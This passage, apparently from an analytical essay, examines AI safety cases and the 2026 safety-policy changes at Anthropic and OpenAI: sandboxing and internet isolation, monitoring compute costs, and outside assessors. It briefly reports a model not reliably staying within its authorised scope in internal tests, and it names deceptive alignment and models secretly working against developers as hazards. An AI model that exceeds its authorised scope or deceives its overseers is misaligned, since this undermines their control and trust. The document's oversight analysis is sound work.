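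Recording doubts helps only if someone acts on them. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to its customer. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that confirms what everyone already believes.

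Feakins and colleagues fear that AI is heading the same way. They say safety cases for frontier models mostly begin when the model is finished and rely on the failure to find problems. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and a bird-strike test is only part of the evidence for its safety. They also think the field lacks agreed hazards to start from. One influential proposal counts only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which excludes psychological harm from sycophancy. They ask whether a misspecified goal becomes a hazard only when somebody can foresee enough deaths, and who would decide.

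Their example shows how hard this is to fix. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the hazardous events below it are a model's weapons-related capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They offer it only as an illustration, but a reader could take the diagram as complete, as the students did with the pruned fault tree. A safety case can show that a claim lacks evidence only if somebody has thought to include the claim.

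Some AI safety researchers are more sceptical of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing them harms people's judgement and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This danger is real, because someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk, from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

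### What Anthropic changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of model ability to a level of protection. Version 3 replaced those levels with a duty to analyse the risks and make a strong case for safety. Mowshowitz examines the consequences in detail in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic must publish regular Risk Reports and explain how each new model changes the analysis in the latest one. For some internal models, it must do this within 30 days of realising that an update is necessary. It also publishes a roadmap of planned safeguards, which it describes as public goals rather than commitments.

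The change could help with unlisted hazards, because a report on overall risk can cover a danger that has no threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the change mostly removed constraints. He argues that the old levels were meant to bind Anthropic, so that the company would have to act or admit that it hadn't. He finds no checkpoint in the new policy that a model must pass before it can proceed. He says a company that badly wants to release a model can always find an argument to convince itself, and in this case "They decide what is a good argument." He also notes that three to six months is a long time between full reports when new models come out every two months.

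By November, Anthropic had added the 14-day wait, which is as definite as any threshold but isn't tied to a particular hazard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this and other voluntary steps a start towards the laws he proposes. One proposal would let regulators block a model above a certain level of ability unless its safeguards matched its abilities.

### What OpenAI changed

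The requirements OpenAI added after July mostly apply before a model's release. OpenAI now isolates any work that runs model-written code and designs its networks so that a single breach is not enough to reach the internet. It explained in November that it trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for a way out. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. As a model gains access to more systems, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and other controls.

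OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says that frontier training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, should not continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers don't face. Its guidelines also cover how to investigate cases of misalignment. Asking for documentation during training partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases begin too late.

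OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, not 20% of the company's total computing. If 1,000 chips are running models under observation, the monitors need about another 200, though the figure varies a good deal between kinds of work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the expanded system covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and every use of Astra.

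OpenAI promised in August to revise its *Preparedness Framework*, but at the start of December 2026 the latest version still appeared to be Version 2, from April 2025. The new rules are spread over a series of announcements, so outsiders must piece together what OpenAI has promised. It is also doubtful whether California's penalties would cover a promise made only in a blog post.

### Are broad safeguards worth the cost?

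A company might get more safety for its money by spending the extra 20% on the hazards it already knows about. In the earlier example, the listed risk was 0.2% after testing and the unlisted risk was 1%. Perfect tests for the listed hazards would lower the total by 0.2 percentage points. A broad safeguard that reduced every kind of risk by the same proportion would match that by preventing one-sixth of the 1.2% total. If the unlisted risk were only 0.01%, the broad safeguard would have to prevent about 95% of the total to do as well.

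The case for broad safeguards depends on the size of the unlisted risk, which nobody can measure. But considering only that risk slightly understates their value, because they also protect against listed hazards when a test has missed something. Monitoring would have been useful in July even to someone who thought OpenAI's list was complete.

OpenAI also says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it doesn't know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. This is one reason both companies now want common rules. Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026) argues that the industry must slow the growth of AI abilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

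### Who decides when there is no fixed threshold?

Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic applies to any safeguard that relies on an overall judgement. Karpf (2026) broadens it in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, where he questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

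Fixed thresholds limit a developer's discretion less than they seem to, since many are vague and the developer can rewrite them. Some safeguards that don't depend on knowing the hazard leave very little discretion. An auditor with access to the records could check whether Anthropic waited 14 days, whether OpenAI's staff paused a run after 30 minutes of doubt, and whether a training system was connected to the internet. Those rules are easier to check than a threshold that refers to "meaningful uplift". Developers have the most discretion in safety cases and Risk Reports, where they judge their own arguments.

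A developer needs some discretion to act on a danger it hasn't defined. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. None of the six thresholds in version 2 of OpenAI's framework measures that. A company that could act only on its thresholds might have had to release the model.

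Outside assessors can make such judgements more credible. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that access will help the assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and talk to OpenAI's researchers.

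The arrangement is narrower than what Altman promised in September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement does not meet that pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

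Apollo also plans to state which questions it could not assess, which a report of a clean result could leave out. But the four claims it will examine all concern models that secretly work against their developers. An assessor with that assignment could easily spend four months at OpenAI without looking into mass persuasion.
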